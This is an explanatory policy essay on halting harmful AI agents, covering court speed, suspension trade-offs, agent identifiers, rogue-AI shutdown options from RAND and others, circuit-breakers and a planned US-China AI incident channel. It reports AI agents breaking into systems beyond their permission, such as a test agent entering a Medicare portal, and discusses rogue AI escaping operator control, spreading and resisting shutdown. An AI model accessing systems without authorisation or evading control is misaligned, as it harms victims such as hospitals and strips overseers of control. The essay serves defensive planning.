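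Even a large model can be transferred faster than a court can act. At one gigabit a second, a terabyte takes about two and a quarter hours to transfer. The Miami court that heard the Amadey case took a day, which was fast for a court, but one of the cloud break-ins that Anthropic described took about three hours. A judge who first hears of such an attack after it has begun will nearly always be too late to protect the first victim.

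Courts can save some time by deciding in advance, as they did in the German order against Emotet and in Microsoft's cases, where they appointed monitors. A judge could order hosts to suspend any server that meets set criteria, such as using credentials stolen in an earlier attack by the same agent. This would work only on hosts within the court's reach, and the criteria would have to be narrow enough for a host to check in minutes.

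### What a mistaken stop costs

A botnet's command server rarely has honest users, but an account that runs agents may belong to a security company testing a client's defences, or to a business whose orders stop if its agent is shut down. How sure a company should be before it acts against such an account therefore depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much harm a correct decision would prevent.

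Suppose that stopping a harmful agent now would save the hospital €200,000, and that wrongly suspending an honest customer would cost that customer €5,000. If *p* is the probability that the agent is harmful, suspension is worthwhile when

*p* × 200,000 > (1 − *p*) × 5,000,

which means when *p* is above about 2.4%. Disconnecting the whole host is a different decision. If 200 other customers would lose €500 each, the disconnection costs €100,000 even if the suspicion is correct. The host's carrier would then need a probability of just over one half. If there were 400 other customers, it shouldn't disconnect the host at all, since the damage to them would equal the most it could save.

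The figures are invented, and a provider should not really suspend accounts on a 3% suspicion. It would be wrong 97 times out of 100, and customers will leave a service they can't rely on. But the calculation shows why a narrow cut needs much weaker evidence than a broad one, such as Microsoft's seizure of No-IP's domains. It also shows the value of a quick hearing, since the €5,000 may fall to a few hundred if an honest customer can get his account back in an hour.

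### Customer checks, revocation and blocking

Several of these measures appear in *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a March 2026 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Ee, Rosen and colleagues consider agents that could run the kind of hacking campaign that now takes tens of experienced people several months. Part of their plan is to "disrupt" such agents while they are operating.

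Cloud companies mainly check that a new customer can pay, and they also ask business customers for a tax number or similar details. Ee and colleagues want model providers to verify customers' identities by more than a means of payment, and they want cloud companies to use checks that also work when the customer is an agent. Payment firms could let only registered agents open accounts or make payments above a certain amount.

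Providers could also revoke a malicious customer's access in an emergency. The report suggests a graduated response for rented computers. Early signs of trouble would justify suspending credentials or slowing the processors, but cutting the power at the data centre would require strong evidence of a major risk. Internet providers would look for traffic typical of such agents, isolate affected networks and discard the agents' communications.

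Of these proposals, customer checks would add the most to existing practice. Anthropic and Microsoft already revoke access, but a ban is much more effective if the operator can't come back under another name. The checks would not help against stolen keys like those Storm-2139 used. Network blocking is the least developed of the three. An internet provider has to recognise an agent's traffic to block it, and according to the report, finding reliable signs of such agents is an open research problem.

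Ee and colleagues call their measures "illustrative starting points rather than validated solutions" and doubt that any one of them would reliably stop a sophisticated agent. They think that in many cases defenders may at best be able to slow the operation down. They also expect skilled operators to host their own models, and note that shutting down computers in several countries would probably require those countries' cooperation. The measures therefore help defenders in the Dutch version of the example but change little in the St Petersburg version.

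### Labels for agents

OpenAI's agents raised a different problem, because Hugging Face could not tell whose they were. *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, by Kraprayoon, Staes-Polet and colleagues, proposes identifiers for agents that deal with critical infrastructure. Each agent would attach a lasting credential to its traffic, which the recipient could verify cryptographically. Nobody could forge another company's credential without that company's secret key. A hospital that saw an identified agent misbehaving could look up who was responsible and call them.

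An identifier is no use if the hospital doesn't notice the misbehaviour, and criminals will not put one on their agents. But if most legitimate agents carried an identifier, a hospital could restrict automated visitors without one. This restriction would inconvenience small developers and researchers, so it makes more sense for a hospital's internal systems than for its public website.

The same researchers suggest a standard format for model providers to report threats from agents, and an exchange where model and cloud companies would share what they see and coordinate their response. In the Belgian example, the hospital could then send one report to the exchange instead of writing to every provider. The exchange could also track banned customers who turn up at a competitor. It would need rules against blacklisting honest customers, since a mistaken report could make someone lose all their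 accounts at once.

### Last resorts

All of these measures depend on finding the agent. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down a rogue AI, meaning one that has escaped its operator's control, as a process that starts with locating the hardware it runs on. Switching it off is fairly straightforward if it is confined to a few known data centres, but according to the paper, tracking it down could be very difficult or effectively impossible if it has spread widely.

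*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, examines three ways the United States might act alone and quickly if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. All three are far more drastic than anything in the botnet cases.

- Nuclear explosions high above the earth could damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Buildings would shield many computers, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack.
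- A shutdown of the internet could target the largest carriers, the domain name system or the physical connections. Most of the largest carriers are probably outside the United States. Twelve organisations run the root servers at the top of the domain name system, and nine of them have their headquarters on American territory. But stored copies of their records would keep most lookups working for about a day.
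- Specialised AI programs could spread from computer to computer and either delete the rogue system or use up the computing power it needs. Vermeer thinks these relatively more promising but highly speculative, and people might lose control of them too.

He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention matters most because the remedies are so poor. The first conclusion is convincing even if you doubt such an AI will ever exist. Programs that delete a rogue AI from other people's computers would also be acting without permission, which Sekoia declined to do with PlugX on a much smaller scale.

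None of the three would be a sensible response to one agent attacking hospitals. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he suggests would do less damage if authorities could identify the targets. His point about planning also applies to small incidents, because a fast-moving agent would leave no time for the kind of preparation that went into the Emotet operation.

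Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, suggests arranging some of the stops beforehand. For accidents, he recommends "circuit-breakers", automatic stops that people can quickly reset, like the halts that stock exchanges impose when prices fall too fast. For a system that resists control, he prefers a planned series of increasingly severe measures, because an adversary would adapt to each one. He is concerned with catastrophes, but a monitor that could have paused OpenAI's agent at the Medicare portal would work much like a circuit-breaker.

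Gruetzemacher also warns against lifting a cutoff before the threat is removed, since the system could resume where it left off. The defenders who fought Conficker made a similar mistake when they let their sinkhole registrations lapse. A host that has suspended an agent's server should not return it to the customer just because the attack has stopped. His framework leaves out detection, verification and the international politics of a shutdown, which are the hardest parts of stopping an agent in another country.

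### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun part of the political work. After President Trump met President Xi in September 2026, they announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The passages on the channel are nearly identical, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese statement uses "AI".

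An earlier attempt to set up an emergency line between the United States and China failed in 2024. American officials went to Switzerland to discuss it, but the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic worry and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The two countries did agree that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Officials told the newspaper that talks about the emergency line resumed in spring 2026 because Anthropic's model Mythos had alarmed both governments.

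The channel between the United States and China is for warnings, and the published statements do not commit either country to stopping an agent. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents, and that their presidents would take the dialogue further in Shenzhen the following week, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week after his statement, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

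A warning could still be enough after an accident. Suppose a Chinese company's test agent broke into an American hospital, as OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal. China has not joined the Budapest Convention, so American police can't use that treaty's round-the-clock contacts to reach a Chinese counterpart. Over the new channel, American officials could send Beijing the addresses and times of the break-in, and Chinese officials could look for the company. If the company was as willing to stop as OpenAI, no court would need to act. A quick explanation might also keep Washington from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants advised an American president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and identifying who was behind the attack emerged as a key need in shaping the international response.

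Before a US-China AI incident channel could work, both countries would need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, said Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Triolo thinks an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources is a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

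Chan's threshold would probably have excluded the Medicare breach, which did little direct damage. Triolo's would have included it, but might produce more alerts than senior officials could read. The two countries could use both thresholds if technical staff exchanged notices of all confirmed break-ins and told their leaders only about those that threaten lives or critical infrastructure. A notice would be most useful if it gave the times and addresses of the attack, the evidence that an agent was responsible, and someone to call at any hour.

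The channel is much less useful against a deliberate operation. Anthropic attributed GTG-1002 to the Chinese state, and if it was right, alerting Beijing would have warned the operators that they had been noticed. If the group had used a self-hosted model in a Chinese data centre instead of Anthropic's, the United States would have had to ask the government Anthropic blamed for the attack to shut the model down.
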